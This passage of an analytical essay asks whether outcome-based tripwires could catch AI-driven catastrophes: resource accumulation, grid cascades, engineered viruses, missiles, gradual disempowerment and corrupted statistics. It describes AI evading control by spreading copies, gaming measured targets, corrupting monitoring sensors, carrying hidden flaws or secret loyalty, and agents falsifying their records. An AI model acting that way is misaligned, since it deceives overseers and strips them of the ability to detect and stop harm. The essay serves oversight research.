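Whether a tripwire would catch growth in resources therefore depends on where the growth happens. Inside an AI company, a tripwire can meet all three conditions for anything larger than a minimal deployment, provided the company checks who authorised each job and acts on what it finds. In the wider economy, an AI that steals would probably set off ordinary fraud controls often enough to slow it down. If the AI instead earns its money honestly and pays its bills, the second condition would fail for every observer. By the time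 the AI was large enough to attract attention, its copies might be in too many places for anyone to shut them all down.

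## Would a tripwire catch irreversible physical actions?

A national blackout, an epidemic or a missile strike would be obvious, whereas an AI that slowly gathers money can pass for an ordinary customer. However, the physical outcomes leave much less time to respond, and switching off the AI that started them doesn't restore the power or cure the sick.

Physical catastrophes are usually the hardest to interrupt and, once they have happened, the easiest to recognise. But a tripwire has to react to the early signs, which can be as ambiguous as a slight rise in network traffic.

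Some physical harm also leaves more room for recovery than the word "irreversible" suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance that a catastrophe happens from the chance that it leads to a permanent loss, such as human extinction:

chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability of avoiding permanent loss if it happens. With invented figures of 1% for p and 90% for Q, the chance of permanent loss is 0.1%. A tripwire that halved p would reduce this to 0.05%, and so would emergency measures that raised Q to 95%. A response can therefore be worthwhile even after the tripwire has failed to prevent the catastrophe.

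### How a power grid trips

Power grids already contain thousands of automatic tripwires. A protective relay measures the voltage at a power plant and disconnects the plant without human approval if the voltage stays too high for a set time, which ranges from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The relay is meant to prevent damage to the plant, not a blackout.

On 28 April 2025, these relays acted as Spain and Portugal lost power. AI did not cause the blackout. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, and found a combination of technical causes, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* quotes the chair of ENTSO-E's board as saying that nothing in the findings indicated a cyber-attack. The event still shows how fast a grid can collapse,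 whatever the cause.

The problem was high voltage. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power or raise it by producing more. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high.

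*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes how large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds during the last minute before the collapse. At a typical setting, the plants would have absorbed about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt of output, so the grid lost roughly 100 megavars of absorption, which pushed the voltage up.

Relays then began to disconnect plants. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage at other plants, which brought their relays closer to tripping. The table gives the times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and the seconds since the first large disconnection.

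| Time | Event | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 megawatts) | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |

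More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

### Why the protection didn't save the grid

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 about 42% of their capacity was not connected. Operators had disconnected some of them earlier because the voltage was too low at the time. Staff switched the reactors by hand, and Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the rise, and some such devices respond within a few hundred milliseconds.

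As a last defence, the grid also cuts off some customers automatically when the frequency falls. A falling frequency means demand exceeds generation, so cutting demand normally helps. This system worked as designed on the main network. But disconnecting customers also leaves power lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. ENTSO-E concludes that the defence plans could not stop the blackout because its cause was high voltage. An automatic response can therefore fail even when it is fast enough, if it was designed for a different danger.

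The early signs were also hard to interpret. Noticeable voltage swings had begun at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, but high voltage wasn't unusual in Spain. According to EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, the grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits, and overvoltage protection had often disconnected plants and customers. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts at times on lines where Portugal's limit was 420, which left little room between an acceptable voltage and one that disconnects plants.

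Some of the sensors were also in the wrong place. Just before the Granada disconnection, the main line was at 417.9 kilovolts, below both countries' limits. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on its local network, where it can be too high even when the control room's reading is normal.

The blackout was reversible. Operators resolved it within several hours (Bayern Innovativ, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, 2026). The relays may have helped, because they disconnect plants before high voltage can damage them. If an attacker destroyed the equipment, operators would have to replace it before restoring power.

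An AI that controls many power plants could start a similar cascade or disconnect all the plants at once. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that spread through dependencies, as in Spain, from failures in which a shared weakness disables many systems together. Automatic controls have a few seconds to stop a cascade but may have no time to stop a simultaneous failure.

### Looking for a virus in sewage

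An engineered virus does harm much more slowly than a failing grid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides such a catastrophe into a hazard (a model that can help someone make a weapon), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Unlike a capability threshold, which responds to the hazard, an outcome-based tripwire can respond only after the release, and it has to detect the virus while few people are infected.

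One method is to test sewage. Infected people shed viruses, so a single sample can contain traces from an entire city, including people who never see a doctor. A laboratory that has a test for a virus can look for it directly. To find an unexpected virus, it can use metagenomic sequencing, which reads short fragments of all the genetic material in the sample. Computers then search these fragments for known dangerous viruses and for signs of genetic engineering.

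Sewage monitoring can give useful early warning of an outbreak. Lungfish (2026), a sewage-sequencing project, found measles in two US states before health authorities had received any reports of cases. But the lead time depends on the disease. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* found that in Marseille, sewage signals rose five days before diagnoses for COVID-19 and nine or ten days before diagnoses for influenza, while for RSV, a common respiratory virus, diagnoses rose first.

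The main difficulty is that a new virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find it. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimates the cost of finding a virus that people shed like the COVID-19 virus. It counts the virus as detected once the laboratory has read 100 of its fragments.

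| Share of people infected before detection | Yearly cost per site, any virus | Yearly cost per site, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $69,100 to $101,000 |
| 0.01% | $2 million to over $1 billion | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The ranges are wide because the underlying studies used different sewers and laboratory methods. Enrichment means capturing the genetic material of a chosen list of viruses before sequencing. It makes detection much cheaper for viruses on the list but may make the system less sensitive to unexpected ones.

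The best published estimate for engineered viruses comes from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that develops this kind of early warning. *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing* estimates that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before it had infected 0.2% of the monitored population, assuming people shed it like the COVID-19 virus. In a city of 10 million, that is 20,000 people. The project calls this estimate a best guess.

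Its false alarms are manageable. The software raised 14 alerts in 35 billion pairs of fragments, and reviewers quickly dismissed 13 of them. The other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US network called CASPER collected 1.2 trillion pairs between December 2023 and December 2025. At the same rate, those pairs would produce about 480 alerts, or four or five a week.

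An alert can correctly identify an engineered virus sequence when there has been no attack. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes one that the network found in sewage and traced to vaccine development. Someone therefore has to investigate an alert before a city closes its schools in response.

Coverage is a bigger weakness. CASPER's published data come from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. The network can't detect an outbreak that starts elsewhere until infected people reach a monitored area.

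### What a two-week delay costs

Because infections multiply, the damage from a delay depends on how fast they double:

infections after the delay = infections at the alarm × 2^(delay / doubling time)

The table assumes a city of 10 million in which the alarm goes off at 0.2%. The doubling times are also assumed, because nobody can know them for a virus that doesn't exist yet.

| Doubling time | Infected at the alarm | Infected two weeks later | Added by the delay |
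|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 20,000 | 320,000 | 300,000 |
| 7 days | 20,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| 14 days | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

If the virus kills one infected person in 100, the two weeks cost 3,000 lives at the fastest rate and 200 at the slowest.

Weekly sampling, laboratory work or officials who want more evidence can delay the response. Better sensors can make up for some of that delay. In a comment on *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing*, the author estimates that ten times as much sequencing would lower the share of people infected at detection from 0.2% to about 0.02%. A tenfold reduction is about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.5 days the alarm would come almost 12 days earlier. Officials would lose that gain if they then waited two weeks to act.

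Even a fast response comes long after the virus is released. If the outbreak began with one person and doubled every 3.5 days, it would take about 50 days to reach 20,000 infections, and nobody could then undo those infections or recall the virus.

But most of the people in the city are still healthy, and later measures can protect them. Isolating the sick, wearing masks and limiting gatherings can slow the spread within days. Treatment can save some people already infected, and vaccines can protect others once manufacturers have produced them.

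Suppose the city responds two weeks late, when 320,000 people have been infected, and its measures lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 days to 7. A week later, 640,000 people have caught the virus instead of 1.28 million. The late response has prevented or postponed 640,000 infections, more than twice the number the delay added. A late alarm cannot prevent the outbreak, but it is still valuable in an epidemic, as it was with the malicious package on PyPI.

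### Minutes to decide about a missile

Crews can't recall a ballistic missile in flight, so if an automated system launches one without permission, the launch is irreversible. Commanders can easily recognise the mistake because they know they gave no order, but the tripwire detects the launch too late to stop it. Slower weapons give people more time to respond. They can call back a drone that needs an hour to reach its target, provided it still receives and responds to their commands.

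The country under attack has a little longer to act. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Suppose detecting and assessing the attack takes 5 minutes and carrying out an order to retaliate takes 10. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide if the missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, and no time if it lasts 12.

Automation could shorten the first and last steps and leave people more time to think, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that some uses of it may instead shorten the time for verification and political judgement. They also point out that a war could begin without an AI deciding to attack. Automated systems on both sides could react to each other while people, with incomplete information, mistake an error for a deliberate act.

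A false alarm in 1983 shows the danger of connecting a tripwire to an automatic response. On 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm because he judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected by clouds as rocket flames. If the Soviet Union had connected the satellites directly to its own missiles, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

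Petrov's doubt was also statistically sound. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Then only about one alarm in 100 is real. Suppose there is also a ground radar that always detects real missiles and gives a false reading one time in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the satellites' errors. If it confirms the satellites' alarm, the probability of an attack rises from about 1% to about 91%.

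Ground radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, so waiting for radar confirmation uses up part of the missile's flight time. Even a correct alarm wouldn't prevent the first harm, because retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight.

### Harm that someone must first build

An AI could do great damage quickly with power grids or missiles because they already exist and it would only have to gain control of them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calls this route "disaster waiting to happen" and contrasts it with a disaster that someone has to engineer, for instance by developing a new technology. Luuk defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" as months to years, and argues that an attack that still requires physical experiments will usually be slow, even with a superintelligent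 AI.

The argument is that intelligence helps in choosing which experiment to run but doesn't make the experiment finish sooner. Luuk's model gives each agent an intelligence β between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best available experiment with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the available experiments would be useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)r

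If r is 10%, an agent with β = 0.1 makes a useful choice 19% of the time and one with β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. It can never be more than 9 times as fast, because 9 is the ratio of the two β values.

Suppose a weapon requires 20 useful experiments, one after another, and each takes a week. The less intelligent agent would need about 105 weeks, the more intelligent one about 22, and an agent that never chose wrongly would still need 20. In Luuk's simulations, such an agent took 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

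These extra weeks give a tripwire more chances to work. The builder has to buy equipment, order materials and find a place to work, and may have to order synthetic DNA from a company that screens orders if the project needs it. People outside can see a large facility being built. If each of 20 weekly steps has an independent 10% chance of arousing suspicion, the chance that at least one does is 88%. At the same rate, taking over an existing weapon in a single step would have only a 10% chance of arousing suspicion.

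Interruption is also easier at this stage. A supplier can refuse an order, or the police can close a laboratory, before anyone is hurt. If the suspicion is wrong, a legitimate researcher loses some time, which is much less harmful than shutting down a city or launching a missile.

A tripwire based on purchases is weakest at telling dangerous orders from legitimate ones, because legitimate laboratories buy many of the same things. Each supplier may see only an ordinary order, much as each cloud provider might see only an ordinary customer. The purchases also come before any harm, so whoever monitors them has to infer what the buyer intends to make.

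Luuk's model probably overstates the delay in some cases. It doesn't cover attackers who reuse earlier results in new combinations, and automated laboratories could shorten each experiment. Running independent experiments at the same time would also save time. If most of the necessary knowledge already exists, the project may need only a few experiments. On the other hand, Sienicki and Sienicki caution that an AI model that answers scientific questions well doesn't necessarily enable its user to succeed in a laboratory.

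Purely digital attacks are the main exception. Luuk concedes that an AI could test ideas at computer speed and act as soon as it gained access, for example by transferring money or changing cloud system settings. If such an attack reaches a power grid, the slow stage of the attack may already be over when the first plant disconnects.

The table compares the outcomes, and each verdict includes the condition that fails. The times for building a weapon follow Luuk's definition of "slow", and the missile times are approximate.

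| Outcome | Time from sign to irreversibility | Fastest response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading grid failure, as in Spain | 24 seconds from the first large disconnection | Automatic voltage control, in under a second | Can be caught by fast controls that fit the failure; interruption fails if people have to act |
| Simultaneous failure of many power plants | Possibly none | Automatic disconnection of customers, in seconds | Interruption fails for the first outage; protection may limit the damage |
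| Release of an engineered virus | None for people already infected; days to weeks for many others | Isolation and fewer contacts, within days | Interruption fails for the first victims; a late alarm can still save many others |
| Unauthorised launch of a ballistic missile | None | None that is reliable | Interruption fails |
| Incoming missile attack | About 30 minutes, or much less from a nearby submarine | Warning and shelter, within minutes | Interruption fails; distinction is also doubtful without a second sensor |
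| Weapon that someone still has to develop | Months to years | Refusing an order or closing a laboratory, within days | Often catchable through precursors; distinction fails if the purchases look legitimate |

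## Which catastrophes escape all three conditions?

An unauthorised missile launch escapes a tripwire only because nobody can call the missile back. One failed condition is enough for a catastrophe to escape, but when the other two hold, engineers can put all their effort into the one that doesn't.

Suppose a tripwire detects a bad outcome 90% of the time, distinguishes a detected outcome from legitimate operation 90% of the time, and stops a recognised one 10% of the time. It works in about 8% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). A faster response that stopped 90% of recognised outcomes would raise the overall success rate to 73%. If all three figures were 10%, the tripwire would work once in 1,000 cases, and the same improvement would raise that to nine in 1,000.

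A catastrophe can also escape even if each condition holds at some point, because a tripwire needs all three to hold at the same time. For example, a process that is easy to stop at first might look harmless until nobody can stop it.

### Handing over control in useful steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe of this kind. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to involve fewer people, and those that refuse lose ground to competitors. *Position*, a version written for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds that the pressure spreads from one part of society to another. People might ask the state to protect their jobs while companies that gain from automation lobby the same state.

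In this account, the process can happen without anyone breaking a law or the AI being hostile. The table shows how it would happen in an imaginary tax office.

| Stage | What happens | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The AI drafts letters, and staff check them | Distinction: this is an ordinary and welcome improvement |
| Middle | The AI decides most cases, and staff approve its decisions | Distinction: approval may mean that staff agree or that they have stopped checking |
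| Late | The AI also drafts tax law and advises ministers, and the experienced staff have left | Interruption: those who would order a change rely on the AI to plan it and carry it out |

Loss of control is hard to detect at every stage because no record can prove that it is permanent. Chin likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it therefore happens downstream, in overseeing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

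Delegation is not itself the bad end-state. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may hand over a great deal to AI and still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A tripwire would have to measure whether people still have these three things.

Most of the available figures don't measure whether people could take back work they have handed over to AI agents. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday, for example, measures only how much work its researchers had handed over.

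A closer measure is how often people overrule an AI. Suppose an AI recommends decisions in 1,000 benefit claims a day, and staff overturn 50 of them at first but only 5 two years later. The count alone doesn't show whether the AI now makes only 5 mistakes a day and staff catch them all, or still makes 50 and staff miss 45. The office could find out by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff catch.

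This would work for one office, but there is no equivalent test for a country. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure either one.

### Would everyone lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. AI might make most films and books, but people with money would still decide which ones succeed. The few leaders who control the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to agree on a halt.

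The critique therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a new way of looking at two older dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people. It estimates that either is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though developers have solved technical alignment.

A reply in the comments, apparently by Kulveit, distinguishes formal power from real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king now has very little say in how much it collects or who spends it. Rich people and heads of government could end up in the same position. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, its leaders might only be approving what the AI has already decided. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards a dictatorship.

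Another commenter objects that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought his parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to those two. If AI gained power in the same way, people would see the struggle.

The example of the kings weakens the claim that nobody would notice. But a king knew which powers he had and who wanted them, while the tax office's staff have no opponent and may welcome the help.

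Some quantities would change early. In the pathway Chin describes, AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic necessities. A government could set a tripwire on wages or unemployment, and it has the authority to pay benefits if the tripwire is triggered. That would address the poverty, but people who live on benefits from an AI-run economy may have even less influence over it. Data on jobs and incomes wouldn't distinguish a comfortable society that can still change course from one that no longer can, because both could have few jobs and good incomes.

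### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual disempowerment may never produce an acute disaster, whereas the "accumulative" risk described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) ends in one. Smaller harms weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt catastrophe.

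Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response.

A tripwire would detect the blackout, but it could easily miss the weakness that makes the blackout fatal. Suppose a society can survive a shock of size 100, and the worst shock in a typical year is 40. If the largest shock it can survive shrinks by 10 each year, that limit will be 40 after six years. A year or so later, a shock no worse than the earlier ones will make the society collapse. Until then, anyone who measured only the shocks would see nothing unusual.

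Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection makes a worldwide crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that the crisis would be permanent, and the world recovered from COVID-19.

She also responds to the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms, arguing that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work and lists the early warning signs of a collapse among the open questions, so the network could inform people but isn't yet a tripwire.

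The separate harms are still visible, and somebody has authority to act on many of them. Police can investigate cyberattacks, and central banks can support failing markets. Before the triggering event, the harms fail the distinction condition because a bad year looks much like the approach of a collapse. After it, the weakened institutions may be unable to interrupt the harm.

### Flaws that pass to later systems

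A hidden flaw leaves no sign until something activates it. The problem is limited if the flaw stays in one program, but developers copy code and AI models increasingly help build other models, so the flaw can spread before anyone notices it. Kasirzadeh mentions corrupted data that spreads through shared training pipelines.

The danger of a shared flaw depends largely on what activates it. If 100,000 machines share a flaw, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of activating it each day, one machine will fail about every ten days. The first failures are then warning shots, meaning small, survivable failures that reveal the danger before it becomes catastrophic. If the owners investigate, they can repair the remaining machines in time.

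Now suppose the flaw is a mistake in how the software handles a particular date. All 100,000 machines fail on the same day, with no earlier failures to learn from. An outcome-based tripwire would trigger only once the disaster was already happening.

Flaws that pass from one AI model to the next add a second deadline, because repairing a model may require going back to a version without the flaw. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, uses each one to help build the next, and keeps only the latest three. If a flaw enters one model and passes to its successors, all three stored models will have it eight months later. If the flaw first shows after a year, the company will have no clean version to return to. Keeping older versions would help, but only if people could still use them in place of the newer ones.

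The flaw escapes detection only while it is idle. Once it is active, its effects can usually be distinguished from normal operation, as when a power station shuts itself down. The developer or operator generally has the authority to withdraw the software. Interruption then depends on whether its copies fail one at a time or together.

This makes a hidden flaw easier to catch than gradual disempowerment, although the damage could be just as great. A regulator could also count how many power companies rely on the same model, which would show how much could fail at once, though it wouldn't reveal a flaw.

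### When the figures themselves go wrong

A tripwire can't work if the AI it guards against also supplies its readings. In the diamond vault example, the AI alters the camera that is supposed to show whether the diamond is still there. An AI could also alter the statistics a whole society uses to judge how it is doing.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Trial and error works well for reducing the number of reported crimes, but much less well for preventing crime. It is also easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies for improving whatever people can measure.

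Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. The city puts an AI in charge of policing and judges it by the number of reported crimes. The AI lowers that number by making forms longer and replies less helpful. Actual crime rises by 5% a year, while the share reported falls by a tenth each year.

| Year | Actual crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
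| 0 | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 12,763 | 35% | 4,522 |
| 10 | 16,289 | 21% | 3,408 |

The number of reported crimes would fall further below a tripwire's threshold every year as the problem got worse. This could happen without the AI falsifying any records, and the people in charge would have good reason to reward the AI.

At this stage, independent researchers could expose the problem by visiting a sample of homes and asking people whether they had been victims of a crime. The mayor could then replace the AI. All three conditions would hold, as long as somebody still paid for the survey and trusted it more than the official figures.

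The three conditions would stop holding if AI systems with similar goals also designed the survey, interviewed the residents and advised the mayor on the results. Detection would fail because no measurement would track the actual number of crimes. Distinction would fail because real and apparent improvement would produce the same figures. Interruption would also fail, since any reform would have to go through the same AI advisers, and the mayor would judge its success by the same statistics. Christiano expects people to keep correcting their measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

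In the comments on his post, Christiano was more hopeful than this suggests. His median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought that most ways of corrupting sensors would, at intermediate stages, leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise, and that this protection would break down only quite late.

OpenAI's agents made clumsy attempts to falsify their records in July 2026, which partly supports him. But METR found these attempts only after the break-in at Hugging Face, so such hints help only if somebody looks for them in time.

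### Taking power by legal steps

None of the cases so far requires anyone to plan the loss of control, but a small group could also use AI deliberately to take over a state. If the group did this through decrees, appointments and new laws, there would be little to detect, because governments announce such steps publicly, and people would instead disagree about what the steps meant.

Germany in 1933 is an example that did not involve AI. On 30 January, the president appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. On 28 February, the president signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties, and on 23 March parliament passed a law that let the cabinet legislate on its own. The three steps took 52 days. Parliament could have rejected that law, but by then the government had arrested many opposition deputies or driven them into hiding.

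AI could remove one of the remaining obstacles for a ruler who wants to defy the courts, which is the need for officials, police and soldiers to carry out the orders. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn the public. If an order requires 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, somebody will almost certainly refuse. If AI does the work of all but ten, the chance that anyone refuses falls to about 10%. In practice people often follow each other, so a refusal among the 1,000 is probably less likely than this calculation implies, but a sufficiently obedient AI would still remove many opportunities to resist.

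Constitutions already contain something like outcome-based tripwires for this danger. Voters can check the date to see whether a president has stayed in office past the legal term, without knowing the president's motives. But if parliament cites an emergency and extends the term by two years before it ends, staying in office becomes legitimate operation. Some citizens will see the extension as a seizure of power and others as a reasonable precaution, and both groups will be able to cite the law.

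So the distinction condition fails first. Courts, parliaments and armies have the authority to interrupt the process at this stage, but they have little proof to act on. If they wait until the facts are beyond dispute, they may have lost that authority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that by the time a coup that uses AI is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and that powerful people will be working against any response.

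A secret component would be even harder to catch. If the AI running a country's weapons were secretly loyal to one person, people might not notice until that person gave an order. In that case detection would also fail, as it does for other hidden flaws.

### Does a slow process leave time for politics?

The same critique presents gradual disempowerment as much less worrying because it is slow. Once it has begun, people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help with it. In the extreme case where everyone is losing power, everyone has a reason to resist. The critique concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

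*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives a sociological version of this argument. It criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies respond to new technology with protest, regulation and conflict. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can bring down a sound bank. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise provoke a strong reaction well before it happened.

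This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, but a weaker reason to expect a timely response, since people may oppose a change and still lose. In an interview about gradual disempowerment, David Duvenaud gives the historical example of aristocrats, who could see what was happening to them but mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth.

In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett draws a different lesson from the example of the aristocrats. Industrialisation reduced their influence, yet people generally don't see this as bad, and he argues that a peaceful decline in human power might be good too. Whether or not he is right, anyone who welcomes that outcome will treat a tripwire's alarm as false even when the sensor is accurate.

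Whether politics can stop the process also depends on how fast it moves compared with lawmaking. Suppose people can't reverse the process once AI makes 80% of a country's important decisions, politicians start to take the problem seriously at 50%, and they then need three years to pass and enforce a law. The law will come in time only if AI's share takes more than three years to rise from 50% to 80%.

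| Yearly rise in AI's share | Time from 50% to 80% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 years | 3 years to spare |
| 10 points | 3 years | Law takes effect at the point of no return |
| 20 points | 1.5 years | 1.5 years too late |

Nobody knows the real figures, or whether a single percentage could represent them. "Gradual" may only mean that no single day is decisive. Christiano wrote in 2019 that the time people have to steer events might look quite brief to an onlooker.

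Lawmaking may also slow down along the way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems do almost everything and nearly all of those doing the work oppose undoing the change. A government might then have the formal power to reverse course but no one to carry out the order.

The most hopeful reply is that AI could help. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, then undo much of the earlier damage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument but also describes how it could fail. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, companies might stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and rival countries might refuse to let each other's AI inspect their systems. It considers this failure more plausible than expected, though still unlikely.

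If the critics are right, gradual disempowerment fails only the distinction condition for some years, then becomes clear while people can still act. If they are wrong, it fails all three conditions. Corrupted statistics also fail all three once nobody keeps an independent count. The two problems reinforce each other, because a society that has handed its decisions to AI is likely to have handed over its statistics too. The other candidates, in their usual form, meet at least one condition.

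| Candidate | Could a measurable quantity cross a line in time? | Who could act? | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Employment and wages could, but they don't measure control | Legislatures, while they can still govern without the AI | All three, unless people recognise it early |
| Accumulated harms before a collapse | Perhaps resilience, but nobody has set a threshold | Separate regulators, each for one sector | Distinction before the triggering event; interruption after it |
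| Hidden flaw in later systems | No, unless a few copies fail early | The developer or operator | Detection while the flaw is idle; interruption if the copies fail together |
| Corrupted statistics | Yes, if somebody keeps an independent count | Officials, if they trust that count | All three once no independent count remains |
| Seizure of power by legal steps | Yes, such as a missed election, unless the law changes first | Courts, parliaments and armies, until the new rulers control them | Distinction at first; interruption later |

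## Can the trigger be moved earlier than the harm?

A tripwire triggered by the harm itself often goes off too late to prevent it. A designer can try to fix this by choosing an earlier trigger, monitoring how the AI works, or changing the system so that the harm takes longer. Smaller failures may also give people time to prepare for a large one. Each approach helps with some outcomes, but most cost money, slow down legitimate work or cause more false alarms.

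### Acting on precursors

Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, because an outbreak is much harder to stop once many people are ill.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI, with eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident. If it did, the assessor escalates immediately, even without confirmed harm, if an AI helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone copied a model's weights out of the developer's systems, or the developer lost control of a model. Otherwise, the assessor groups incidents that share a cause, rates the harm on a five-level scale, and checks for cross-border effects, irreversible damage and near misses.

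The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. They found that five warranted an international response and two warranted an alert, and they discarded the other three.

The argument for early triggers is that no single party sees the whole chain of events. A developer may notice that someone has stolen its model weights, but it can't see what the thieves do with them. Doctors or police may see the later harm without knowing about the theft. If a rule applies only after confirmed harm, the developer may learn that it applies too late to act, or never learn at all.

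None of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, so that part of the argument is based on the wording of existing laws. The closest to a weapons threat was an alleged ricin plot in India, which did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Excluding it may have been right, since the accused already knew some toxicology. But the same criteria would exclude a plot in which the AI's role came to light only later. Accepting a reasonable suspicion of AI involvement at the first step would catch such plots but would also cause more false alarms.

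### What the law requires developers to report

According to Gomez and colleagues, all four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is similarly limited. It counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

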